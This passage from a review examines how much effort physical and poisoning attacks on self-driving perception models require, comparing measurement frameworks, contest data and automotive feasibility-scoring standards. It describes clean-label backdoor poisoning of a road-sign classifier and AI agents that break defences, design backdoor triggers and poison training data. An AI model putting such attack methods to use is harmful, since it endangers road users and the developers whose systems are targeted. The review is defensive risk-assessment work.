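Attackers may prefer easier methods. A traffic cone stops a driverless car without the work that Wong and colleagues put into designing patterns that stopped simulated ones. In Fortune (2020), Povolny of McAfee called it "quite improbable" that attackers would use the altered speed sign before truly autonomous vehicles existed. Waymo now runs such vehicles in several American cities, and the people known to interfere with them use cones, eggs and blades. This is evidence that people who want to stop or damage a car prefer simple methods, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who wants a crash that looks like an accident.

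Alternatively, attacks on models may happen without anyone recognising them. Many people who saw McAfee's taped sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Mirsky expects that a driver whose car reacts to a phantom will have no idea why. If the driver corrects the error, there may be no report.

Errors that no attacker caused can also be hard to explain. *PaniCar* (2025) investigates why cars on autopilot have crashed into emergency vehicles, and finds that flashing emergency lights disturb object detectors run on video from commercial driver-assistance cameras. Adding object tracking did not solve the problem. If an attacker used a light to cause a similar failure, an investigator might well blame this known fault.

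A lack of confirmed cases sets only a loose limit on the number of attacks. If investigators recognise each attack with probability r, the chance that they recognise none of N attacks is (1 − r)ᴺ. That chance drops below 5% after five attacks if r is 50%, but only after 299 if r is 1%. Investigators are probably much more likely to recognise an attack that causes a fatal crash, which the authorities investigate, than one that briefly slows a car. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence that serious attacks are rare than that minor ones are.

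At present, there is more evidence that attackers prefer cheap methods, because many cases have been observed. The argument for hidden attacks shows only that they could go unnoticed. A car maker could look for them by comparing the signs its cars detect with the signs on the map, and sending someone to inspect places where the two repeatedly differ. This check would also find worn and misplaced signs, so it could be worth doing even if nobody is attacking. It would probably miss a phantom that lasts half a second, unless the car had saved the video.

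## Effort measured by carrying out an attack

Confirmed attacks on driving models are too rare to show how much work an attack takes. A few researchers have therefore carried out attacks themselves, or studied people who did, and recorded the effort. Most of their figures cover computing but not human work.

### A framework for measuring damage and effort

*RMF* (2024) presents the Risk Measurement Framework, a program that runs a poisoning attack on a neural network and records the damage and the attacker's effort. The framework follows ISO/IEC 27004:2016, an international standard for measuring how well an organisation's information security performs.

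Under the standard, an analyst first chooses attributes, the properties the organisation needs to know about. Measuring an attribute gives a base measure, such as an accuracy of 94%. The analyst uses a formula to combine base measures into a derived measure, such as a damage score, then compares the derived measures with decision criteria to get an indicator, which should help the organisation decide what to improve.

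| Attribute | What it covers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker has to know about the network | Steps |
| Attacker's goal | What the attacker has to do to achieve the goal | Steps |
| Attack specificity | What it takes to cause a chosen or a random wrong label | Steps |
| Attack time | Running the attack, including training and using the network | Seconds |
| Computational resources | The least hardware the attack needs | Processor share and memory |
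| Accuracy, average precision, average recall and F1 score | Damage to the network's performance | 0 to 1 |

A step is a sub-goal the attacker has to reach, such as choosing a backdoor or training a substitute model. Precision is the share of the network's "stop sign" answers that are correct, recall is the share of real stop signs it recognises, and the F1 score combines the two.

The researchers tried the framework on a small network that classifies German road signs. They poisoned half of the training images with a clean-label backdoor attack from a public library of attacks and defences. They gave the network no countermeasures because they wanted to measure the greatest damage for the least effort.

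The attack took 21 steps (10 for knowledge, 6 for the goal and 5 for specificity) and 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, on a desktop computer. It used 9% of the processor and 8,138 MB of graphics memory. The researchers calculated the damage by subtracting each performance metric from 1 and adding the results.

| Metric | Before the attack | After the attack | 1 minus the value after |
|---|---|---|---|
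| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average recall | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Total | | | 3.89 |

The published damage score is 4.62, but this method adds four numbers that are each at most 1, so the score cannot exceed 4. The same calculation gives 0.22 for the undamaged network, not the published 0.1. The corrected figures still show an almost complete failure, so the conclusion about damage stands. However, the total counts much the same failure several times, because the F1 score depends on precision and recall.

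Since a backdoor normally spares ordinary images, the accuracy of 0.06 presumably applies to images that contain the trigger.

### Why the results stay separate

The framework measures damage, steps, time and computing resources. The researchers don't combine the last three into one effort score because they know of no common scale for steps, seconds and megabytes. They also have no effort figures for other attacks, so they can't judge whether 21 steps is a lot. They mention running two attacks on the network but give effort figures for only one.

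This caution is reasonable. If one attack is lower than another on every measure, the separate results are enough to rank them. If it takes fewer steps but more computing time, the ranking depends on how the two are weighed against each other.

Computing and labour could both be expressed in money, but only if someone recorded how long each step took. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, 1,037 seconds of computing would cost about $0.58. At $50 an hour, the labour would cost $175 if each step took ten minutes and $1,050 if each took an hour. The framework measures computing time to a hundredth of a second but only counts the steps, even though the labour probably costs far more.

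That count is hard to interpret because steps differ in difficulty. Choosing a backdoor could take a minute, while writing and correcting an optimisation routine could take days. An analyst could also raise the count by splitting one step into three, without changing the work. In this case study, the library automated much of the work, so the researchers probably spent less effort than someone starting from scratch would have.

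The time and memory figures are also imperfect measures of the attacker's effort. The 1,037 seconds include training the network, which the developer usually does in a real poisoning attack, so much of the "attack time" may be the victim's. An attacker who trained several substitute models to test the poison would need more time. The memory figure is close to the full capacity of the 8 GB graphics card. Common machine-learning software reserves nearly all available memory by default, so the figure may reflect the card's capacity more than the minimum the attack needs.

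The largest omission is the cost of getting the poisoned images into the training set. Half of the 133,000-image dataset would be about 66,500 images, compared with the 20 that misled lane detectors in the experiments by Han and colleagues. At an invented $5 to make and insert each image, 66,500 would cost $332,500. A much smaller share might have worked, but the researchers did not look for the minimum.

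They nevertheless call the risk "critical", the highest of three levels in a European risk standard, and describe the effort as low. The damage supports a severe rating if an attacker can get the images in. The claim of low effort has less support because they had no other effort to compare it with.

### Training time against attack time

Charles Meyers, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, separates the developer's computing from the attacker's. In the method of Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, the two costs are

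training cost = c × t_train × N_train

attack cost = c × t_attack × N_attack

where c is the price of the hardware per unit of time, t is the time per sample and N is the number of samples. Both sides have similar hardware, so c is the same. Meyers and colleagues call a model broken if improving it costs more than finding an input that makes it fail.

They estimate the attack time with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here, the model "survives" until it gives a wrong answer under attack. If T is the time until that happens, the survival function S(t) = P(T ≥ t) is the chance that the model is still right after time t, and the area under its curve is the average survival time. For example, if the failure rate were a constant 10% per second, S(t) would be e^(−0.1t). The model would survive for ten seconds on average, and it would still be right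 on 37% of inputs after that time.

Meyers and colleagues observe that training takes hours or days while a successful attack takes seconds. They conclude that ResNet, a widely used type of image network, is "hopelessly insecure" against even the simplest attacks by someone with full knowledge of the network. Deeper networks withstood attack slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to run, which an attacker can overcome with a faster computer.

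Whether a model counts as broken can depend on whether effort is measured as time per sample or total time. Suppose training takes ten hours on 50,000 images, or 0.72 seconds per image, and an attack takes two seconds per image. The attack takes longer per image, but the developer needs the full ten hours to retrain the model, while the attacker may need only one pattern that works.

Even the total includes only the computing for digital attacks, so it would greatly understate the cost of an attack that also needs printing and fitting, such as the car camouflage designed by Lyu and colleagues.

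*A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, extends the comparison to money and electricity. The group found that newer and more powerful hardware shortened training, but that its extra expense and power use far outweighed the small gain in accuracy. This result helps a developer choose hardware but gives little information about an attacker's total budget.

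On simple artificial data, Meyers (2024) found that retraining a model to resist attacks increased computing time exponentially without reliably preventing confident errors. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in time proportional to the number of examples. Retraining may therefore take the developer more computing than the attacker needs to respond. In the artificial-data experiments, Meyers (2024) also found no general relationship between how long an attack ran and how well it worked.

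### Repeating a published road-sign attack

An attacker who starts from a published paper also has to get the method working. Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested how hard this is in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They used the version of GRAPHITE, a published method for making patches that mislead a road-sign classifier, that assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

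The feasibility of an attack can be divided into reproducibility and applicability. Reproducibility is whether someone else can repeat the attack from the published description and code. Applicability is whether the attack still works in conditions the attacker cannot control, after the errors from printing a patch, placing it on a sign and photographing it.

Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version of the attack because the paper did not describe every step precisely. Some settings appeared only in the published code, which had technical faults they had to fix. Over a set of simulated views, the patches had a success rate of 75.37%, close to the published digital result of 77.53%.

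The success rate fell to 54.97% when the researchers optimised the patches with a different set of simulated views. They suspect that the attack relies too heavily on its default settings. A paper can therefore be reproducible in the narrow sense and still overstate how well its attack works.

A test of whether the attack would work in practice simulated small errors in the patch and changes in the camera image. Without these changes, the success rate was 0.70. Brightening the image reduced it to 0.35, and changing the perspective reduced it to 0.23. Combining these two changes with stronger colours, a slight rotation of the patch and a shift in its hue reduced it to 0.07. Results varied widely between signs.

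They also printed patches on ordinary paper and attached them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. The attack withstood changes in lighting fairly well, but a small change in the camera's angle could determine whether it worked. They treated this as a qualitative test and gave no success rate.

Hamon and Junklewitz had expertise in both artificial intelligence and security, but in limited time they could not find a reliable way to make patches that worked on a physical sign. They conclude that an attack under real road conditions would take significant resources and knowledge, and that this should lower the assessed threat. They add that the assessment would change if the potential impact were much larger, as in an attack on a whole fleet.

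This is direct evidence that developing an attack takes work even when the method has been published, but it concerns a single attack. Other teams have had better results, including Eykholt and colleagues with their stickers and Wang and colleagues with the three attacks they rebuilt. However, Wang and colleagues had advice from the inventors, which may have saved them a good deal of work, and a criminal could not count on getting such advice.

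Poor reproducibility also raises the total cost of development. If the first attacker pays D and every later attacker has to repeat a share r of the work, then k attackers pay D × (1 + (k − 1) × r) in total. With hypothetical values of $50,000 for D and 40% for r, each later attacker pays $20,000 before using the attack. Working code and clear instructions bring r closer to zero. Hamon and Junklewitz say they spent considerable time programming, but they did not record the hours, so their study does not provide a value for r.

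### An evasion contest in which queries misled

Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a contest that gives some indication of how much time people need to carry out an attack. In August and September 2021, contestants had 42 days to alter ten fraudulent web pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could see each detector's score but not its code. The organisers ranked them by successful evasions and then by the number of queries. Four teams evaded every detector with every page.

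| Final rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | 2 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Not reported |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Not reported |

The two winners used the fewest queries, but they took 42 days, or up to 84 person-days, while one person working alone took 12 days and finished third. The winners therefore spent up to seven times as much effort, although Apruzzese and colleagues give the increase as eightfold. The fourth team used by far the most queries, but it automated them and probably needed little human effort.

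These are calendar days, so they set only an upper limit on the time worked. The winners may have done little before their first submission. But even if the two of them worked full time for only the last 11 days, they would have put in 22 person-days, compared with the other contestant's 12.

Putting a price on both queries and working time shows which attack costs less overall. The winners used 288 fewer queries than the third-place contestant but may have spent 72 more person-days. If a day of work costs $400 (an invented figure), their attack is cheaper only if a query costs more than $100. If they spent ten extra days, the threshold is about $14. In the test of production cars by Wang and colleagues, each drive past a sign took about three minutes, or $2.50 of one person's time at the same wage. The car and the test site would add to that, but a few hundred extra queries could still cost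 less than weeks of expert work.

The rules also affected the results. A public leaderboard showed every team the query count it had to beat, and the winners said they had first considered copying the detectors' behaviour into a substitute model, which takes many queries. An attacker outside a contest has no reason to minimise queries unless they are expensive or attract attention.

The winners relied on extensive knowledge of how web pages work. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such expertise impossible to quantify, partly because a contestant may make a lucky first guess. In a separate malware contest, the winning attackers evaded every detector with a simple, known technique. Experience can shorten the recorded time of an attack, which then understates the effort if the attacker took years to gain that experience.

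### Estimating hours from a record of code

Apruzzese and colleagues propose estimating human effort from a project's commit history, the dated record of changes to its code, because few researchers take part in contests with dated submissions.

An analyst could estimate a programmer's working time by adding up the gaps between successive saved changes, leaving out long gaps on the assumption that the programmer had stopped working. For example, if someone saves changes at 9:00, 9:40, 11:10 and 16:00, the estimate is 2 hours and 10 minutes when gaps of more than two hours are left out, but only 40 minutes when the limit is one hour. The method would need testing on projects whose programmers also recorded their hours.

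The code history can be missing. Only 51% of the 88 security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public code, and a team that uploads a finished program all at once leaves no record of how it was developed. Reading, planning and failed experiments may also leave few changes in the code. For a physical attack, a simple log of hours spent on programming, making the object and testing it would be more informative and would take researchers little effort to keep.

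### Whether AI agents reduce the work

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run programs and read the results. If agents can do the programming, attacks may take less human labour, which most of these studies did not record.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break published defences against adversarial images. One agent broke 75% of the defences that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%. In the final version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

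An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 and took roughly 20 to 45 minutes, depending on the model. At $0.51 per attempt and a success rate of 13%, breaking a real defence would cost about $4.

That price leaves out the human work of preparing the test. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 papers whose code was public but could run the code from only 46. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of manual effort. Three hours on each of the 165 failures would total about 500 hours.

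The best agent on real code failed on 40 of 51 defences. In 20 of those cases it did not get past the first task, making the code accept an image and return an answer in a usable form. Hamon and Junklewitz also spent much of their time on other people's code. AI agents have improved quickly at this kind of ordinary programming, so it is probably where they save an attacker the most work.

In newer studies, AI agents do more of the attacker's work, though the targets are language models instead of vehicles. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), agents designed triggers and produced poisoned training data without human intervention. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by improving on known ideas.

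Agents can also attack ordinary software, and some attacks on cars, such as Tencent's work on Tesla, begin with access to the car's computer. The two best systems in *ExploitGym* (2026) turned software flaws into working attacks in 157 and 120 cases, within a two-hour limit per case. The researchers had switched off standard defences, and the success rate fell substantially when they turned them on.

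Defenders can use the same tools. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared how well agents attack and repair software, and found that whether attackers or defenders had the advantage depended on the system and the type of flaw. The agents worked alone, so the results do not show how many hours they would save a human attacker or defender. None of these studies timed people attacking a driving model with and without an agent.

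How much labour an agent saves on a physical attack depends on how much of the work is programming. If programming makes up a share s of the labour and an agent makes it k times faster, the remaining labour is 1 − s + s/k of the original. If k is 10, an attack that is 60% programming would need 46% of the original labour, and one that is 20% programming would need 82%. An agent could reduce the programming that Hamon and Junklewitz had to do, but a person would still have to print each patch, fix it to a sign and test it from different angles.

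## Expert ratings of how feasible an attack is

Because few researchers have measured the work an attack takes, car makers rely mainly on expert estimates. The car industry uses a common scale for different kinds of effort, although the RMF researchers knew of none. Experts put each requirement of an attack into a category worth a set number of points.

### Five factors and a total

Attack potential is the effort a successful attack requires. The method for rating it comes from ISO/IEC 18045, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 automotive cybersecurity standard, adapts the method to vehicles. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, explain the method's five factors, which are much the same as those for smartcards. They are elapsed time, which covers both finding the weakness and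 carrying out the attack; expertise; knowledge of the item, which is the information the attacker needs about the component; window of opportunity, which is the kind and duration of access; and equipment.

*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting lists the points in the automotive standard as follows.

| Factor | Points, from easiest to hardest |
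|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One week 0, one month 1, six months 4, three years 10, ten years 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

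The analyst adds the points. A total of 0 to 13 means high attack feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The factors cover much of the attacker's cost, but they leave out the risk of being caught and count money only through the type of equipment. They also combine the cost of developing an attack with the cost of using it, whereas smartcard evaluators rate the two separately.

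Because the points are added, time is the only factor that can take an attack out of the "high" band by itself. An attack that requires a secret only a few people know, but is otherwise trivial, gets 11 points, so its feasibility is still rated high. That seems wrong if the attacker has no way to learn the secret.

The time scale also varies between methods. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe EVITA, an earlier research project on vehicle security, which used the same points for the other four factors but scored time much more strictly. An attack that takes a month gets 4 points, one that takes six months gets 10, and anything longer gets 19.

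### How a rating becomes a risk

Rating attack feasibility is one part of TARA, the standard's procedure for threat analysis and risk assessment. For the stop sign, an analyst would first define the item, such as the camera system that recognises signs. The analyst would then identify what needs protection, here the correctness of the system's output, and the damage if that protection fails, here a car driving into a junction without stopping. Finally, the analyst would work out the ways an attacker could cause this, rate how feasible each one is, and use the rating of the most feasible.

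The analyst separately rates the attack's impact on road users' safety, finances and privacy, and on the vehicle's operation, as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The company then decides whether to reduce the risk, avoid it, share it with another party or accept it.

The standard leaves the rule for combining the two ratings to the user. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, number both ratings from 1 to 4. If I is impact and F is feasibility, their risk matrix follows this formula:

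R = max(1, round(5 × I × F / 16))

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under this rule, an attack that could kill someone gets the lowest risk value if its feasibility is rated very low. A car maker might then accept the risk, so an error in that rating could be serious.

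UN Regulation 155 also gives the ratings legal weight. The *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), from the NIS Cooperation Group of EU member states, the European Commission and ENISA, describes the regulation's requirements. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after sale. It must keep assessing risks, plan its response to incidents and manage the security of its supply chain. Authorities cannot approve a new type of vehicle for the EU market unless the manufacturer has such a system. The regulation lists manipulated sensor inputs as a threat, and the manufacturer must show how it detects, prevents and monitors them.

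*TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) adds that manufacturers must renew the certificate for this system every three years, and that a TARA under ISO/SAE 21434 provides evidence for approval.

### Two attacks scored as an illustration

The scores below are only an illustration. One attacker uses public research models to design a pattern, then prints it and puts it on a stop sign. The other inserts altered recordings into a car maker's training data through a supplier. The impact is severe in both cases.

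| Factor | Pattern on a stop sign | Altered training recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months: 4 | Six months: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 27 |
| Attack feasibility | High | Very low |
| Risk value in the matrix above | 5 | 1 |

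The score of zero for knowledge is right only if a pattern designed on a research model also fools the car. That is doubtful, because only two of 30 combinations worked when Wang and colleagues tested production cars. If the analyst decides that the attacker needs confidential details of the model in the car, the total rises to 18, feasibility falls to medium and the risk value falls to 4.

The poisoning score depends even more on one judgement, that the attacker has to get inside a supplier, which is why the window of opportunity gets ten points. If the car maker trains on a dataset to which anyone can contribute, the window is rated easy and the total falls to 18, which raises feasibility from very low to medium and the risk value from 1 to 4. If the attacker also needs only public information, the total falls to 11, the same as for the stop sign.

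The same expert judgements can produce different ratings. With EVITA's points for time, the stop-sign attack scores 17, which makes its feasibility medium.

### Other methods, other answers

ISO/SAE 21434 also recommends two simpler methods. One uses the exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector (how remotely the attacker can work), C for complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs, and U for whether a user must take some action. The other method uses only the attack vector and gives a higher rating the farther away the attacker can be.

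Benyahya and colleagues regard both methods as limited to software and network vulnerabilities. The methods are poorly suited to some attacks on perception. For example, putting tape over a sensor, as in the attack Laskov describes, requires touching the car, so the attack-vector method gives it a low feasibility rating even though it may need little equipment or time.

Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *PSP Framework*, make a similar objection using the example of reprogramming engine controllers, a common form of tampering. The attack-vector method rates the feasibility of this attack as low because it requires physical access. But the attacker is often the owner, who has unlimited access to the car and may pay a workshop to do it.

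They propose adjusting the standard's ratings with evidence from social media, such as how often people discuss a type of tampering. For suppliers of the tampering, they also suggest a break-even calculation like the earlier one for profit-seeking attackers, with the fixed cost multiplied by the number of competing suppliers, n:

sales needed = n × FC / (p − v)

FC is the fixed cost, p is the highest price an owner would pay and v is the cost per sale. If FC is $50,000, p is $270 and v is $20 (invented figures), one supplier needs 200 sales to break even, while a market with four suppliers needs 800. This method ties ratings more closely to observable prices, but nobody is known to sell altered stop signs, so an analyst would have no price to use. The social media evidence is also unstable. When Oberti and colleagues used only recent posts, the car's diagnostic port replaced direct physical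 access as the most likely route for reprogramming.

Röttgermann and colleagues tested how much the choice of method changes the rating when the experts' judgements stay the same. They compared the standard's attack-potential method with HEAVENS, another automotive method, which gives four of the factors 0 to 3 points each and leaves out time. So they set the time points in the standard's method to half the sum of the other four. Across all 256 possible combinations, the two methods gave the same rating in 189, or 74%. HEAVENS gave a higher feasibility in 55 cases and a lower one in 12. The two ratings never differed by more than one level.

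The disagreement in the other 26% comes entirely from the arithmetic. Röttgermann and colleagues also expect different experts to choose different inputs, and point out that a numerical system cannot remove this uncertainty.

They consider elapsed time secondary, and Kühr and colleagues leave it out because most of the attacks they rated exploit characteristics of the hardware. Leaving it out may simplify the rating, but it makes the result less useful as an estimate of cost, because elapsed time comes closest of the five factors to measuring the attacker's labour.

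### The Irvine scores

In April 2024, Chakraborty and Chen, at the University of California, Irvine, proposed a different kind of rating, which scores only the likelihood of an attack, not the harm it would do. From 56 papers on physical attacks against perception, they identified eight types of attack and seven metrics that could affect an attacker's choice. The metrics are the attacker's knowledge; the attack's effectiveness, robustness in different conditions, deployability, stealth and financial cost; and whether researchers had tested the attack on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle.

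They have so far scored only deployability, stealth and cost. Each gets a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 is the most attractive to an attacker. The risk score is the product:

Risk(A) = P(A | R₁) × P(A | R₂) × P(A | R₃)

Here P(A | R₁) is the chance that an attacker uses attack A, given its rating on the first metric.

| Type of attack | Deployability | Stealth | Cost | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
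| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch with a calculated pattern | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

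Chakraborty and Chen multiply the values because they designed the metrics to be independent, but the laser attack suggests they may not be. It gets the lowest value on all three metrics largely because it needs elaborate equipment, which is bulky, conspicuous and costs $10,000. Multiplying the values counts this need three times and gives a score of 1/27, or about 0.04. Counting it once would give 1/3, the same score as a specially shaped object.

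The formula would be wrong even if the metrics were independent. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of using an attack, and none of the three metrics changes that chance, so each value is also 50%. The combined chance should stay at 50%, but multiplying the three values gives 12.5%. A correct formula for independent metrics would also divide by the attack's underlying probability, once for each metric after the first. The scores are also not probabilities, since a score of 1 would then mean that someone is certain to use the attack.

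The ratings can still be used to rank attacks. A printed image is at least as attractive as every other attack on all three metrics, so it comes first whatever values the categories have. Other positions can change with those values. If "medium" were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and fall below specially shaped objects.

Changing a single category can have the same effect. Chakraborty and Chen rate the cost of camouflage as low, although it may require printing and fitting a covering for a full-size car. A medium cost would reduce camouflage's score to 0.30, again below specially shaped objects. They rate the cost of projection as high, whereas Nassi and colleagues price their equipment at a few hundred dollars. A low cost would raise projection's score to 0.11, above electromagnetic interference. Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that their values are subjective and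 that finding the real ones requires a user study.

Leaving out effectiveness may matter more than any of these choices. A printed image scores 1 whether or not it changes how the car drives. Multiplying the patch's 0.67 by the 6.67% success rate from the production-car tests would give 0.04, the laser's current score. The laser's score would also need to be multiplied by its success rate, but Chakraborty and Chen describe laser attacks as highly successful in experiments, so the laser could end up ahead of the patch. They plan to add the four missing metrics. If they multiply the scores by these metrics, each one can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, so the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

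### Nearly the opposite ranking

Kühr and colleagues used four of the standard's five factors to rate more than 30 published attacks on cameras. Among attacks that alter the scene, their ranking nearly reverses the Irvine one. Projectors and lasers aimed at objects got risk values of 4 or 5, while stickers, printed patterns and specially shaped objects got 1 to 3.

Much of the difference comes from the attacker's knowledge, which Chakraborty and Chen do not score. Kühr and colleagues add 11 points if the inventors of an attack assumed full knowledge of the model. For example, a sticker attack might require an expert (6 points) and specialised equipment (4 points) but work from a distance (0 points). It scores 21 with full knowledge, which is low feasibility, and 10 with no knowledge, which is high feasibility. If the impact is severe, the risk value is 3 with full knowledge and 5 with none.

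The Irvine ranking rates projectors and lasers lower because they are conspicuous, which the standard's factors do not cover. Kühr and colleagues also measure the window of opportunity by the distance at which researchers tested the attack. A projector that works from far away therefore gets a good rating even if passers-by can easily see it.

Neither ranking reliably reflects how much effort the attacks take. The 11 points reflect what researchers assumed, and an attacker may need less because some patterns also work on models they weren't designed for. But the low success rate on production cars suggests that zero points for knowledge is too few. A fairer comparison would rate a sticker separately for attackers with and without the model, using a different success rate for each.

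### Whether poisoning is easy

Chakraborty and Chen considered only physical attacks that need no internal access to the driving system, so they did not rate poisoning. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated both evasion and poisoning in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They applied TARA and the equivalent procedure for accidental hazards to camera perception in highly automated cars.

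| Attack | Feasibility | Reason given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images in a training dataset | High | Easy injection | High |
| Crafted object in the scene | Medium | Physical access | High |
| Sticker that hides a vehicle | Medium | Physical proximity | High |

This is the reverse of the illustrative scoring above, in which the stop sign attack was easy and poisoning very hard. The main reason is a different assumption about access. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads images to a dataset. They leave the training pipeline out of the assets they analyse, so they do not examine how the images would get past a car maker's selection and checks. Gupta and Passerone, by contrast, concluded that poisoning generally requires privileged access. A "high" feasibility rating is reasonable for an open collection of images, but there is little support for applying it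 to a manufacturer's own fleet recordings.

The disagreement about feasibility does not change the risk level, which is high for all three attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues state that the ratings are their own judgement and that they did not check them against incident data or with a panel of experts.

Poisoning can also rank highly for reasons unrelated to cost. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses DREAD, a method that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Poisoning the model that makes driving decisions scores 3.8, and faking a sensor's identity scores 3. Poisoning scores higher because it affects more users (4 against 1) and is easier to discover (4 against 3). The experts scored the two attacks equally for damage and reproducibility and gave both a 3 for exploitability, so the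 higher overall score does not mean they rated poisoning as easier to carry out.

The EU assessment by the NIS Cooperation Group involved many more people. Experts from the member states identified 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles and rated the impact and likelihood of each. Fourteen risks were rated critical in impact and medium in likelihood, the highest combination that any risk received. In one of them, an attacker uses adversarial techniques to change how automated driving works. In another, a hostile state manipulates the system during training so that it misbehaves in certain situations abroad or on command.

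Evasion and this form of poisoning therefore got the same rating, although the attackers would be very different. A few people with a printer might be able to make an adversarial pattern, while the poisoning scenario assumes a government, perhaps one that pressures a supplier, which may find access relatively easy to get. The group points out that such a supplier could bypass many of the controls that vehicle approval requires. Its experts knew of no recorded attack directly on a car's onboard AI, so they based their "medium" rating on what they found plausible, not on how often attacks have happened.

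Tying such ratings to the available evidence can make them less dependent on opinion. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for how concrete the research on a threat is. They range from theory that does not concern any particular application to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. If the top level required a confirmed malicious attack, neither evasion nor poisoning of a driving model would reach it. A scale like this is easier to check than an expert's impression, but it gives higher ratings to threats that researchers like to study.

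That could be a serious bias for poisoning. Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed more than 170 papers and rated attacks by exposure and severity instead of a points total. They found that more research is needed on attacks during training, on whether attacks transfer between models, and on complete systems. These gaps match the most disputed inputs to the ratings above: how an attacker gets data into training, how much knowledge an attack requires, and whether fooling a model affects the car.

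### Whether experts agree

Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps they examined in the standard's TARA depend on expert opinion. They developed TARA 2.0 partly to make this visible. For each route of attack, the experts give themselves between 0 and 1 for certainty (c), peer review (r), use of measurable tools (m) and impartiality (p). The average is the objectivity index:

O = (c + r + m + p) / 4

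In a trial on a highly automated vehicle, the experts scored themselves 1 for peer review because several people took part, but 0.5 for impartiality because some worked for vehicle manufacturers. The index is a third dimension alongside impact and feasibility, so that a company can see which high risk ratings are based on confident assessments.

A rating is more useful when it shows how sure the experts were. But the experts assess their own objectivity, so an overconfident group would get a higher index than a careful one. The index is also an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. A group that scores 1 for certainty and peer review but 0 for tools and impartiality gets the same index, 0.5, as a group that scores 0.5 on everything.

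TARA 2.0 also adds the level of automation to the feasibility factors, because a human supervisor can interrupt an attack. In one example, an attack with medium feasibility for a Level 4 vehicle would have high feasibility for a Level 5 vehicle. The attacker does the same work in both cases, but that work is more likely to lead to harm in the Level 5 vehicle, so such a rating is harder to interpret as a measure of effort.

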